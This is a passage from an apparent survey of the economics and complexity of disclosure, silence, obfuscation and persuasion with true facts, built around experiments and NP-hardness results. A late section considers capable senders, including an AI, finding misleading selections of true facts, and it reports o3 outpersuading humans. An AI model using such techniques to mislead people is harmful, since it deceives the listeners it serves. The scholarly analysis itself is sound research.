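Suppose a seller shows that a car's wiring is original and doesn't mention floods. A flooded car with original wiring could have neither rust nor a new carpet, but the first constraint requires at least one of them, so this car was never flooded. If the seller had shown only that the carpet was original, the car could still have been flooded, with rust and new wiring. A buyer who takes silence about floods to mean the car was flooded would reach that conclusion in both cases.

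With many attributes, working out whether a car could still be flooded is NP-hard, because a fast general method for doing so would also solve 3-SAT. Take any 3-SAT problem, which is a list of three-part conditions on yes-or-no attributes, and suppose buyers know that every flooded car satisfies all the conditions, while cars that were never flooded can have any attributes. If the seller says nothing, the car could be flooded exactly when some set of attributes satisfies the whole list. Estimating the sceptical price even roughly is just as hard, because it is $4,000 if the conditions can all hold together and $10,000 if they can't.

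The difficulty falls mainly on honest sellers, as it did with the bank's portfolios. One example of a flooded car that fits the facts shows that a flood is still possible. To rule out a flood, an honest seller has to show that no such car exists, and there may be no short proof of that.

A buyer who can't do the calculation can ignore the constraints, or use only the ones he can follow. This enlarges S, and the minimum over a larger set is never higher, so he still can't overpay. But he also discards honest information. In the example, he offers $4,000 to the seller who showed the original wiring, although those facts prove the car is worth $10,000. If the owner values the car at $7,000, there is no sale, and the two lose a combined gain of $3,000. An owner who can get a certificate that the car was never flooded avoids this problem, so ignoring constraints mostly hurts sellers whose proof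 is indirect.

### Speakers who may have nothing to show

The sceptical rule is safe with any truthful seller, but it is accurate only if sellers with better products would have proved that their products were better. Milgrom's buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In 1985 Ronald Dye studied what happens when the listener cannot verify it. In Dye's model, as Jiang (2019) describes it in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, the sender may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none.

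In a hypothetical market of 80 used cars, 20 each are worth 10, 20, 30 and 40, and only half of the cars of each quality have been inspected. The owners of the other 40 have no certificate and don't know what their cars are worth. If inspected owners show certificates for 30 and 40 and hide those for 10 and 20, the silent sellers are the 40 uninspected owners, whose cars are worth 25 on average, and 20 owners who are hiding bad news. These 60 cars are worth 21.67 on average, so that is what buyers pay for a car without a certificate. An owner with a certificate for 20 does better by hiding it, and an owner with one for 30 does better by showing it. No owner gains by switching, so unraveling stops with the certificates for 10 and 20 still hidden.

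If 90 percent of owners had certificates, only those with the worst cars would hide their certificates, and silent sellers would get about 14.6. The price a silent seller gets therefore depends on buyers' estimate of how many sellers have certificates.

Buyers in this market are still right on average, as the average-belief rule requires. A buyer who assumed the worst would offer only 10 for silent sellers' cars, less than half their average value. To do better, he must average over all the states that silence leaves open, weighting each by how likely a seller in that state is to be silent. When constraints link the attributes, this averaging is a counting problem like those in Bayesian networks, which are at least as hard as finding a single bad state.

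Jiang considers a sender whose amount of evidence has no upper limit. For example, new hedge funds often trade with their own money before they accept outside investors. The manager then shows part of the trading record to investors, who don't know when the fund began trading. He can leave out the oldest weeks but can't pick out only the good ones. However long a record he shows, there may be earlier losses, so investors can never be sure they have seen everything.

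Extreme scepticism would make any record worthless. Jiang describes an equilibrium in which the manager shows nothing, because investors would take any return as a sign that he had hidden many earlier losses. They then invest based on their prior alone.

To rule this out, Jiang assumes that managers show the full record whenever that is one of their best options, and that investors take unexpected disclosures at face value. Suppose each week is high (H) or low (L), and only the number of high weeks minus the number of low weeks matters. If a manager's record is L H L H H, oldest first, he gets the highest difference, 2, by showing either the last two weeks or the last four. In equilibrium he shows at least four, because a fund that has traded for only two weeks can't show four.

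Some managers show early losses that they could have dropped. If every fund with a losing record showed nothing, an empty record would look so bad that funds with slightly more low weeks than high ones would rather show everything. An investor who sees early losses therefore can't conclude that the record is complete, and has to work out which funds would have shown the same record.

### Choosing in advance what to accept

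A listener can decide in advance which evidence to accept, rather than work out what was left out in each case. Glazer and Rubinstein study a speaker who always wants the listener to accept a request and a listener who wants to accept only in good states. The speaker can make one of the true statements that the state allows, and that statement may contain several facts. The listener's persuasion rule lists the statements that lead to acceptance. The best rule minimizes the probability of a wrong decision, given that the speaker will make an accepted statement whenever one is available.

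In one of their examples, a speaker has done two tasks and scored between 0 and 1 on each. The scores are independent, and all values are equally likely. The listener wants to accept if the scores add up to at least 1, but the speaker can show only one of them. A listener who judged that score by its content alone would accept anything above 1/2 and be wrong a quarter of the time. Because the speaker shows the higher score, the listener does best to accept only scores of at least 2/3, which reduces the chance of error to a sixth.

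The listener's best rule for judging evidence can look arbitrary. Suppose there are five facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to accept the speaker's request if at least three do, but the speaker can show only two. A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong in the ten cases out of 32 in which exactly two facts support the speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein show that accepting only neighbouring pairs, such as facts 2 and 3, cuts the errors to five cases. Under the best rule, facts 1, 2 and 3 form one group and facts 4 and 5 another, and the listener accepts only if shown two supporting facts from the same group. Any three supporting facts include such a pair, so the listener never rejects a request she should accept, and wrongly accepts in only four cases.

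Once the listener has the rule, they only have to look up the statement to apply it. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the listener gains nothing by accepting some statements at random, and that the listener doesn't need to make a binding promise to follow the best rule. If the speaker responds to the rule in the right way, following it is also the listener's best reply.

The hard part is finding the rule. Suppose a company interviews programmers and has time to test each applicant on only one skill. Suitable applicants have two of the skills a, b and c, and unsuitable ones have only one. The six possible types are equally common. If the company hires anyone who demonstrates a or b, it hires all the suitable applicants, since every pair of skills includes a or b. It also hires two of the three unsuitable types, so it makes the wrong decision a third of the time. No other list of accepted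 skills does better.

Suppose there are hundreds of skills, and only certain pairs make an applicant suitable. There is one unsuitable type for each skill, and all types are equally common. Accepting a skill lets in one unsuitable type, and accepting neither skill in a suitable pair shuts out one suitable type. Adding a skill from a shut-out pair to the list of accepted skills never increases the total number of errors, so some best list includes at least one skill from every suitable pair. Finding the smallest such list is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

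Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, compares rules like this with a conversation in which the applicant claims to have two skills and the company then picks one at random to test. Suitable applicants always pass, and unsuitable ones pass half the time. With three skills, the company is wrong a quarter of the time instead of a third. The choice has to be unpredictable, because an applicant who knew which skill the company would test could lie about the other.

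Sher shows that the best rule for such a conversation is the solution to a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time. The best one-shot rule is the solution to the same program with certain quantities restricted to whole numbers, and programs with that restriction are NP-hard in general. A listener who can ask a follow-up question may therefore make fewer mistakes and need less computation to plan the interview.

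One-shot rules are also easy to find under a condition that Sher calls foresight. It requires every good state to have a piece of evidence that is hardest to fake, meaning that anyone in a bad state who could produce it could also produce all the other evidence available in that good state. The listener can then insist on that evidence, and a fast network-flow algorithm finds the best rule. The applicants don't meet this condition, because for each skill a suitable applicant has, some unsuitable applicant has only that skill.

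### How far a fast method can fall short

Without such structure, even a roughly optimal rule is hard to find. Sher proved that finding the best one-shot rule is NP-hard, and *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2024) builds on that result. A listener can always choose the better of "accept everything" and "reject everything", which is right at least half the time, and so at least half as often as the best rule. The paper proves that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a fraction of the best rule's accuracy that exceeds one half by any fixed amount.

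Since the crude choice is right at least half the time, the ratio can approach 2 only if the best rule is almost always right. So for any fast method, there are cases where a nearly perfect rule exists but the method produces one that is right little more than half the time. This remains true when the speaker can always stay silent.

These are worst cases, and Hoefer and colleagues also find easier cases. If each state allows at most two statements, a fast method gets within a factor of 1.1 of the best rule. If the speaker can prove any true claim, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the best rule is simple, because the listener can insist on proof that the state is good. But "fast" means fast relative to the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of facts about a product.

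If neither side commits in advance, a fast method can find an equilibrium. Hoefer and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, the listener is right at least half as often as under the best rule. The crude choice gives a guarantee that is at least as good.

They also consider a sender who commits to a disclosure policy, as the prosecutor does, but can show only evidence that exists in the actual state. In general, this sender's problem is even harder than the listener's. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a payoff within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, where n is the number of states and ε is any number above zero. With a million states and ε = 0.5, that factor is 1,000. The hard part is deciding, for each piece of evidence, whether it should lead the listener to accept or reject.

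The speaker's problem becomes easy if one message, such as silence, is available in every state. Hoefer and colleagues show that it then reduces to ordinary Bayesian persuasion, in which the speaker just recommends an action, and a linear program finds the best policy. Most speakers can stay silent, so usually the speaker can find its best policy quickly but the listener can't quickly find its best rule. These results concern different games, though, because the speaker commits to its policy in the first and the listener commits to its rule in the second.

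### What people make of silence

Most experiments on silence use problems that a computer would solve instantly. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders couldn't lie, and they earned more when the guess was higher. Receivers earned more when it was accurate. Unraveling should have led to full disclosure, but senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and receivers weren't sceptical enough about the hidden ones.

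In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) repeated this experiment with numbers from 1 to 5. Sixty students each played 50 rounds in a fixed role, without learning how they had done. Senders revealed 6 percent of the 1s, 29 percent of the 2s, 73 percent of the 3s and more than 90 percent of the 4s and 5s. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed 2.25 on average, but the hidden numbers averaged 1.79.

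Complete scepticism would also have been a mistake. Under the experiment's payment formula, a receiver who always guessed 1 after silence would have earned about 90 points per silent round, compared with 93 for always guessing 2. The best guess depended on what these senders did, and some hid 3s and 4s.

Another 60 students played a version with two independent secret numbers, in which the sender could reveal both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected that receivers who saw one number and a blank would realize what the blank meant. In theory, a sender who reveals only one number must be hiding a 1. Senders revealed just one number in 37 percent of rounds, and in 87 percent of those cases the hidden number was no higher than the one they showed.

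Receivers didn't make this inference. Their average guess for a hidden number was 2.58, higher than in the one-number game, although the hidden numbers averaged only between 1.8 and 1.9. When asked for their beliefs, they put the hidden number at 2.44 on average if the sender had revealed the other number and at 2.36 if the sender had revealed neither. The difference wasn't statistically significant. They also thought there was a fair chance that the hidden number was higher than the revealed one. Their guesses barely changed over the 50 rounds.

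Senders overestimated how sceptical receivers would be. They thought receivers would guess 1.75 after seeing only one number, and they revealed 33 percent of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17 percent in the one-number game. Given how receivers actually guessed, senders would have earned more by hiding more of their 1s and 2s.

Feedback can help. Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed more over time when participants learned the outcome of each round, and nearly everything when participants also switched roles. The results don't seem to be worse when senders might be uninformed and have nothing to disclose, as in Dye's model. Farina and Leccese report that two older experiments with this feature produced results broadly in line with theory.

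Unraveling fails partly because receivers are naive, but also because senders have to reason about one another. In *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) isolated the second cause by replacing the receivers with a formula. Each participant in a group of six played a worker with a known productivity of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 or 200. Workers who revealed their productivity earned that amount minus a fee. The others earned the average productivity of everyone who stayed silent.

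With a fee of 100, the best worker would get 507 after revealing, which is more than the overall average of 483, so this worker gains even if nobody else reveals. The second-best would get 482, and so gains by revealing only if the best worker also reveals, which lowers the average of the rest to 458. Each worker after that has to think one more step ahead, so the fifth needs five steps. In theory, all but the weakest worker reveal.

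Benndorf and colleagues made the reasoning easier in two ways. They lowered the fee to 28 for some groups, so nobody needed more than about two steps of reasoning. They also let some groups watch each other's choices for five minutes and revise their own, so nobody had to predict what others would do. The table gives the results for the top five workers in 44 groups.

| Fee | Could workers see each other's choices? | Share who revealed | Groups in which all five revealed |
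|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 55% | 0% |
| 100 | Yes | 67% | 42% |
| 28 | No | 78% | 30% |
| 28 | Yes | 95% | 73% |

In the hardest version, none of the 11 workers with a productivity of 448 revealed it. This fits the same team's earlier experiment with a similar game, in which 82 percent of participants reasoned at least one step ahead, 45 percent at least three and only 7 percent five.

To interpret silence correctly, a listener therefore has to judge how far ahead the speakers think. The workers who stayed silent had an average productivity of about 411 in the hardest version and about 272 in the easiest. An employer who assumed the worst and valued them at 200 would have been off by more than half in the hardest version, but much closer in the easiest.

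## How hard is it to find the true statements that mislead?

In the experiments on silence, each sender had only one or two numbers and could immediately see which ones to hide. The choice gets harder when a speaker has many facts and the effect of each depends on the others.

Suppose one of six people stole a painting, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to have done it. That makes six possible worlds, w1 to w6, one for each thief. Person 1 did it, so w1 is the true world. A speaker wants the listener to believe the false claim E, that the thief was person 2 or person 3, who are brothers. The speaker can disclose any of three true facts:

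- F1: The thief had a key. This leaves w1, w2, w3 and w4.
- F2: The thief is left-handed. This leaves w1, w2, w3 and w5.
- F3: The thief came by car. This leaves w1, w4, w5 and w6.

The listener takes facts at face value, making inferences from what they say but not from the speaker's choice of which to disclose. Its initial belief in E is 1/3. Either F1 or F2 alone raises this to 1/2, and the two together raise it to 2/3. F3 clears both brothers, so disclosing all three facts lowers the belief to 0. The speaker therefore mentions the key and the left hand (F1 and F2) but not the car (F3). The average-belief rule doesn't protect this listener, because the listener doesn't consider what the speaker would have said in other worlds.

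Three facts allow eight selections, and anyone can try them all. Fifty facts allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

Testing the facts one at a time isn't a reliable shortcut. Suppose there are seven suspects, three of them siblings, and the speaker wants to blame a sibling. The listener's belief that a sibling is guilty starts at 3/7, or 43 percent. One fact clears the youngest sibling and one outsider, which lowers the belief to 2/5, or 40 percent. Another fact clears the youngest sibling and a different outsider, which by itself also lowers the belief to 40 percent. A speaker who tested each fact separately would discard both, but together they leave two siblings and two outsiders, which raises the belief to 50 percent.

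### A proof, an error and a repair

In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) turned this into a general problem. The input is a list of possible worlds with their probabilities, a set of facts, a claim and a threshold. The question is whether some selection of the facts raises a face-value listener's belief in the claim to the threshold. Wojtowicz concluded that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed selection can be checked quickly. This would help explain why law, advertising and public relations need so much skilled labour.

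The proof started from exact cover, another NP-complete problem. Suppose some volunteers have each offered to work on certain days, and an organiser wants to know whether some group of them would cover every day exactly once. Wojtowicz described a way to turn any such problem into a persuasion problem that was supposed to have the same answer.

Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found that the translated problem can have a solution when there is no exact cover. In an exact cover, no two of the chosen volunteers may share a day, but Wojtowicz's translation only ensured that no day was shared by *all* of them. Suppose one volunteer offers Monday and Tuesday, another offers Tuesday and Wednesday, and a third offers Monday and Wednesday. No day is common to all three, so the translated problem has a solution. But any two of them share a day, so there is no exact cover.

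Grastien also showed that the translation could not have worked, because it set the threshold at 1, where the persuasion problem is easy to solve. If some selection of true facts makes a listener certain, adding more true facts can't undo that, so the speaker only has to disclose everything and see whether the listener becomes certain. The true world fits every true fact, so a claim that passes this test must be true. A listener who interprets true facts correctly can become very confident of a false claim, but never certain of it.

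For thresholds below 1, Grastien gave a new proof that the problem is NP-hard. It also uses exact cover, but each fact now both helps and hurts the speaker. Take three volunteers: A offers Monday and Tuesday, B offers Wednesday and Thursday, and C offers Tuesday and Wednesday. The corresponding persuasion problem has one fact for each volunteer and 162 equally likely worlds:

- No fact excludes the first 108 worlds. The claim is true in 54 of them and false in the other 54.
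- Each of the four days has 12 worlds in which the claim is false. The fact for any volunteer who offers that day excludes all 12.
- Each day that a volunteer offers adds one world in which the claim is true, and only that volunteer's fact excludes it. There are six of these worlds.

The first fact to cover a day removes 12 worlds that hurt the speaker and one that helps. A second fact covering the same day removes only another world that helps. The speaker therefore does best by covering every day exactly once.

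| Facts disclosed | Remaining worlds where the claim is true | Remaining worlds where it is false | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 102 | 37.0% |
| A | 58 | 78 | 42.6% |
| A and C | 56 | 66 | 45.9% |
| A, B and C | 54 | 54 | 50.0% |
| A and B | 56 | 54 | 50.9% |

A fast method for deciding whether any selection reaches 50.9 percent would also decide whether an exact cover exists, and the same holds for any number of volunteers and days. Wojtowicz posted a revision of the original paper in September 2025 and still states in the abstract that persuasive messages are NP-hard to find.

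### The best selection and a good one

In the table, a speaker who discloses everything gets within one percentage point of the best result. In Grastien's proof, the gap is small for any problem with many days. With n days, full disclosure always produces a belief of exactly 1/2, and the best selection beats it by less than 1/(4(1 + 2n)), or about a quarter of a percentage point for 50 days. In these cases, the best selection is hard to find but helps the speaker only slightly more than disclosing everything.

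Other cases are much harder for the speaker. Suppose data leaked from a large company, and the speaker wants to blame an employee. The real culprit is a contractor whom none of the speaker's facts can clear. Each fact clears one customer and one employee. Exactly two facts clear each customer, and they clear two different employees, whom we will call linked. The listener initially thinks a customer is much more likely to be responsible than an employee, so the speaker has to clear every customer, and therefore at least one employee from every linked pair.

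No two employees still under suspicion are then linked, and the more of them there are, the more strongly the listener believes that one of them did it. So the speaker needs a large group of employees with no links between them. This is the same problem as finding a large group of people on Facebook who are all friends with each other, with friends and strangers swapped. In 2007 David Zuckerman, building on work by Johan Håstad, proved that unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a group within a factor of N^(1−ε) of the largest, for any ε above zero, where N is the number of people.

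For large numbers and suitable priors, therefore, some selection of true facts can raise belief in the false claim to 99 percent, but no fast method is guaranteed to find a selection that raises it even to 1 percent. Disclosing all the facts doesn't help, because that clears every linked employee.

But this difficulty depends on the claim being vague. If the speaker wants to blame one particular employee, the best selection is every true fact consistent with that employee's guilt. Each of these facts can only rule out other suspects, and any other fact would clear the employee. With 50 facts, the speaker can find the best selection in 50 checks.

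A speaker with a vaguer claim can try this method on each world in which the claim is true and keep the best result. If there are K such worlds, the resulting odds in favour of the claim are at least 1/K of the best possible odds. This is because the best selection of facts must leave at least one of these worlds possible. When the speaker applies the method to the most probable of those left, they disclose every fact in the best selection, and perhaps some more, so no additional rivals remain. For example, if the claim is true in ten worlds and the best selection gives odds of 90 to 1, this method gives at least 9 to 1, or a belief of 90 percent. Someone who wants to mislead can therefore do well by choosing one specific false story and telling every truth that fits it.

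Misleading true statements are also easy to find for some vague claims. Wojtowicz mentions a case where each fact is a random draw from a bell curve and the claim is that the curve's mean is high. The speaker only has to show the highest draws. If the true mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the top five of 20 draws average about 1.2. A listener who takes them for five typical draws sees an average so high that it would occur by chance only about once in 300 times.

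### Who can check a selection?

The other half of Wojtowicz's result, that a selection is easy to check, assumes that someone can go through the list of worlds, look up each one's probability, and add up the probabilities. That is practical for 162 worlds but not for the roughly 10¹⁵ worlds of a product with 50 yes-or-no facts. Even if a Bayesian network describes their probabilities compactly, checking a selection can be as impractical as finding one.

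A listener with limited computing power can make the speaker's task easier. The speaker only needs to know what the listener will believe, not the correct posterior. If the listener forms its beliefs by a fast method that the speaker knows, the speaker can run that method on each draft.

Wojtowicz suggests that the gap between finding and checking also helps explain why people are open to persuasion when all the relevant information is public, but this doesn't follow for the problem as defined. A listener who has every fact and a manageable list of worlds can apply all the facts at once instead of searching for a selection. In the painting example, that exposes the speaker immediately. The result therefore better explains why persuasion is hard to produce than why it works.

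### Patterns in facts that everyone has

Public facts can surprise people who haven't noticed the patterns in them. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) describes an imaginary conversation in which Ann thinks Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her for examples of wars between two democracies. She suggests Britain and the United States in 1812, and he asks her to leave out colonial wars. She can't think of another example and concludes that Russia may not be so dangerous.

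Bob hasn't told Ann about any war she didn't know about. She had sorted wars by date and place, and he got her to sort them by type of government. She can check his pattern against the wars she remembers, but she would have to think of other patterns herself, and some might suggest the opposite conclusion. She also doesn't ask whether Russia is a democracy, although Bob's argument depends on it.

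Aragones and colleagues model the search for patterns as linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. For example, an economist might try to explain countries' growth rates using a few of the many variables recorded for each country. R² is the share of the variation in growth that the regression accounts for. Aragones and colleagues prove that deciding whether some set of k available variables reaches a given R² is NP-complete for every R² above zero.

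There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 13 variables from 100. A computer that runs 10 million regressions per second would need more than 22 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster would need about eight days, but doubling the number of variables to 200 would make the search impractical again.

Their proof also starts from exact cover. Half of the variables stand for the volunteers in the earlier example, and some of the observations stand for the days. The formula has to produce 1 for every day, so it fails if no volunteer covers a day or if two do. Other variables and observations prevent the formula from using fractional weights to correct an overlap.

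A listener can quickly confirm, by running a single regression, that the speaker's 13 variables fit the data as well as the speaker says. Finding out whether another 13 fit better and suggest a different conclusion may require the whole search. A good fit also means less if the speaker has tried many patterns, and the listener usually can't see how many. If an irrelevant pattern has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting this well, a speaker who tries a billion such patterns can expect to find about a thousand that do.

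According to Aragones and colleagues, people may improve a pattern by adding, dropping or replacing one or two variables at a time. Two people who search this way from different starting patterns can still hold different patterns after a long search. A speaker who supplies the first pattern may therefore influence which one the listener settles on, even if the listener later examines the data independently.

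Aragones and colleagues leave open how well a fast method could approximate the best regression. They also write that NP-complete problems tend to be hard even on average, under any reasonable assumption about which cases come up. That claim is too strong, because random 3-SAT problems with few conditions per variable are usually easy.

### Persuading with models

A speaker can also offer an interpretation of facts that everyone can see. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Schwartzstein and Sunderam study a listener who knows the data but isn't sure how to read them. A model, in their sense, specifies how likely the data are in each state. The listener starts with a default model and switches to the speaker's if it fits the data better, where

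fit of a model = sum over states of prior × P(data | state, model)

After choosing a model, the listener applies Bayes' rule as usual.

In one example, a founder's first three companies failed and the next three succeeded. Under the default model, the founder has a fixed chance of success, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This model has a fit of 1/140, and under it the next company has a 50 percent chance of success. A speaker who wants investment says that the founder learned from the failures, so the chance of success was drawn afresh after the third company. This second model has a fit of 1/16, almost nine times better, and under it the next company has an 80 percent chance of success. The listener adopts the second model, although the speaker has disclosed nothing new.

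A Bayesian would take into account that the speaker could have put the turning point anywhere. Suppose a Bayesian listener initially saw a 10 percent chance of one turning point, equally likely to fall in any of the five gaps between companies. The record would raise that probability to about 26 percent, and the next company's chance of success to about 56 percent. The listener in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory puts the next company's chance at 80 percent because it compares the speaker's model only with the default, not with the other models the speaker could have offered.

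Kai Barron and Tilman Fries tested these ideas experimentally in *Narrative Persuasion*. Stories about the data shifted people's beliefs, and stories that fitted the data better were more persuasive. The participants who told the stories seemed to anticipate this, since they tailored them to the data.

Rival speakers can keep offering models that fit the data better. As *Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes the theory, this ends with a model in which the data were inevitable whatever the state. In the founder's case, a rival would say that those six results were bound to happen however able the founder was. No model can fit better, so the listener is left with the prior, which gives the next company a 50 percent chance. Competition has removed the exaggeration along with everything the listener could have learned from the record.

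*Causal Persuasion* instead studies speakers who reveal additional variables. Its listener gives up a causal story only when new data refute it, and never returns to it. If there is always a speaker who gains from exposing each remaining false link, the listener ends up with the true model. This condition is demanding because there may be errors that no speaker gains from exposing.

### Planning for every state

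The speakers so far knew the true state and looked for something to say about it. A sender who commits to a policy, as the prosecutor does, must plan for every state. A linear program can find the best policy quickly relative to the number of states, but there may be far too many states to list.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) gives the example of a financial adviser to an investor who is choosing between two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be poor, solid or volatile, independently of the other. The investor cares about short-term returns, which are 0 for a poor stock, slightly above 1 for a solid one and 2 for a volatile one. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a solid stock and 0 for the others.

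If the adviser reveals everything or nothing, the investor picks a solid stock a third of the time. The adviser does better by recommending the solid stock when there is exactly one, and either stock at random otherwise. The investor then buys a solid stock whenever there is one, which is 5/9 of the time. Following the advice is rational because the recommended stock has a slightly higher expected short-term return than the other.

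If each of 50 stocks can be one of three types, there are 3⁵⁰ possible states. Dughmi and Xu prove that the sender can still find and carry out the best policy in polynomial time if the stocks are independent and have the same probability of being each type. If payoffs can't be negative, a simpler policy, which labels each stock "high" or "low" without looking at the others, achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best payoff.

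If the stocks are independent but have different probabilities, computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard. But a sender who can draw random states from the prior can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, even if the stocks are not independent. The method draws a sample of states, adds the actual state, and solves the linear program for those states alone. The sender's payoff may fall slightly short of the best, and the receiver may do slightly better by ignoring a recommendation. With ten actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and both of these losses limited to 0.1, the guarantee requires more than a billion sampled states.

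Restricting the number of messages can make the problem much harder. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) proves that getting within any constant factor of the sender's best payoff is then NP-hard in general. The paper also gives a fast method for one problem, in which an adviser tells a seller about a buyer so that more trades take place. With ten messages, this method achieves at least 57 percent of the greatest possible gains from trade.

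The difficulty also depends on how many people receive each message. In *Persuading Voters*, Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020) find that a sender who wants to swing an election can efficiently compute the best private message for each voter, but that finding the best single message for all voters is largely intractable.

Economists call it cheap talk when the sender can't commit to a policy and the messages don't have to be true. The listener believes a message only to the extent that the sender would have reason to send it in some states and not in others. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to get within a certain constant of the sender's best equilibrium payoff. A sender who can commit may use any mix of messages, but one who can't must be willing to send each message in every state where the policy calls for it, and this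 depends on which other messages are in use.

The constant in the proof is 1/113,792 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem leaves open whether a sender who accepts a loss of one percent can plan quickly. Babichenko and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the sender can gain anything by giving information is NP-complete. Both problems are easy when the listener has only two actions, such as convicting or acquitting, or when there are few states.

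### What a very capable sender needs

These hardness results apply to every sender, including an AI, and faster computers don't help much with exhaustive search. A machine that tests a billion selections per second can try every selection of 50 facts in 13 days. With 100 facts it would need about 40 trillion years, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time.

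A sender rarely has to search like this, though, because listeners have limited attention. Some also set their own limit, like the employers in Wojtowicz's example who accept at most three letters of recommendation. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three facts from 50, and about two million ways to choose five. A limit on length can therefore save the listener time but also make it easier for the sender to find the most misleading selection.

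NP-hardness also rules out only a method that works in every case, and a sender may be free to choose its cases. Suppose its search finds a convincing selection for one false claim in a hundred. If a thousand claims would serve its purpose equally well, it can expect to succeed with about ten. Wojtowicz compares finding a persuasive selection to finding a mathematical proof. That problem is also NP-complete if the length of the proof is limited, but mathematicians still find proofs.

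A sender who can influence which facts exist may not have to search for true statements that mislead. For example, the bank built the booby-trapped securities itself, and the speaker chose the two primes.

Persuading people doesn't always require choosing facts well, either. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports three experiments with OpenAI's model o3. In the first, success required disclosing specific pieces of information, and o3 did no better than chance when it couldn't see the target's mental state. In the third, which tested real persuasion, o3 succeeded 66 percent of the time and human persuaders 45 percent. That experiment also had the largest gap between the persuaders' actual success and the success they would have had with a perfectly rational target.

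## What do people do with true reports that are hard to process?

A speaker who has to disclose a fact can often still choose how hard it is to work out. A lender can state the total cost of a loan, or list a dozen separate fees and leave the borrower to add them up. Obfuscation means giving true information in a form that is needlessly hard to process. Most studies of obfuscation show how people treat a report they know they may have misread. These studies use calculations a computer would finish instantly, so they can't show directly what people do with problems nobody can solve.

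### Adding up twenty numbers

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) adapted the game from their experiment on silence. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and must report it truthfully but chooses the report's length. A report of length one is the secret number itself. For a longer report, up to length 20, a computer picks that many random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that add up to the secret number. The receiver then has 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator.

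The receiver earns 110 points for an exact guess, 102 for being off by one, 90 for being off by two, and so on down to −54 for being off by nine. The sender's payoff depends only on the guess and rises from −54 points for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 10. In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds each, taking a random role in every round. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

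If long reports leave receivers unsure enough, the unraveling argument applies, and only senders with a 1 have any reason to complicate. What happened was quite different:

| Secret number | Reports with 15 or more numbers | Reports with 5 or fewer | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 49% | 28% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | 5.2 |
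| 6 | 25% | 46% | 6.0 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | 6.9 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | 7.7 |
| 9 | 13% | 73% | 8.6 |
| 10 | 9% | 80% | 9.6 |

A quarter of all reports had the maximum length of 20. For these reports, the secret number averaged 3.5 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.1. Part of this gap arose because the computer entered a random guess when a receiver ran out of time, which happened with about a tenth of these reports. Without those cases, receivers still guessed about half a point too high on average.

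This made obfuscation profitable. Senders whose number was 2 could expect to earn 71 percent more, measured from the lowest possible payoff, than if receivers had known every number. Receivers earned about 31 percent less than they would have with full information.

In the experiments on silence, senders ended up revealing nearly everything once participants got feedback and switched roles. Participants did the same here, but senders kept obfuscating. Receivers' average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten, but senders learned too. Those with a 1 lengthened their reports from an average of 14.5 to 16, while those with a 10 shortened theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. In separate sessions without feedback, receivers made errors of about the same size.

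### Trusting one's own arithmetic

After reports of 16 to 20 numbers, receivers guessed 4.2 on average, though the secret number averaged 3.6. Most receivers seem to have realised why senders chose long reports, so a failure to understand this probably doesn't explain the high guesses. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what the average secret number had been when reports were this long. Only 12.6 percent gave an answer above the true average for their session, and Jin and colleagues classify these people as naive. The average answer was 2.5, so most participants were more suspicious of long reports than they needed to be.

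Another explanation is that receivers trusted their sums too much. Jin and colleagues gave 160 participants a test with four sums of 20 numbers each, and asked how many they thought they had got right. Of these participants, 33.8 percent overestimated their score. Jin and colleagues estimate from the test answers that participants got a sum right 72.5 percent of the time.

To see why this matters, suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. Only about 5 percent of long reports in the experiment came from a sender with a 7. If wrong sums are equally likely to be any of the other nine numbers, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the secret number really is 7:

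0.05 × 0.725 / (0.05 × 0.725 + 0.95 × 0.275/9) ≈ 0.56

If the sum is wrong, the secret number is probably much lower, and the best guess under the payoff table is 6. A receiver who is certain of the sum guesses 7, even if they understand the sender's motives well.

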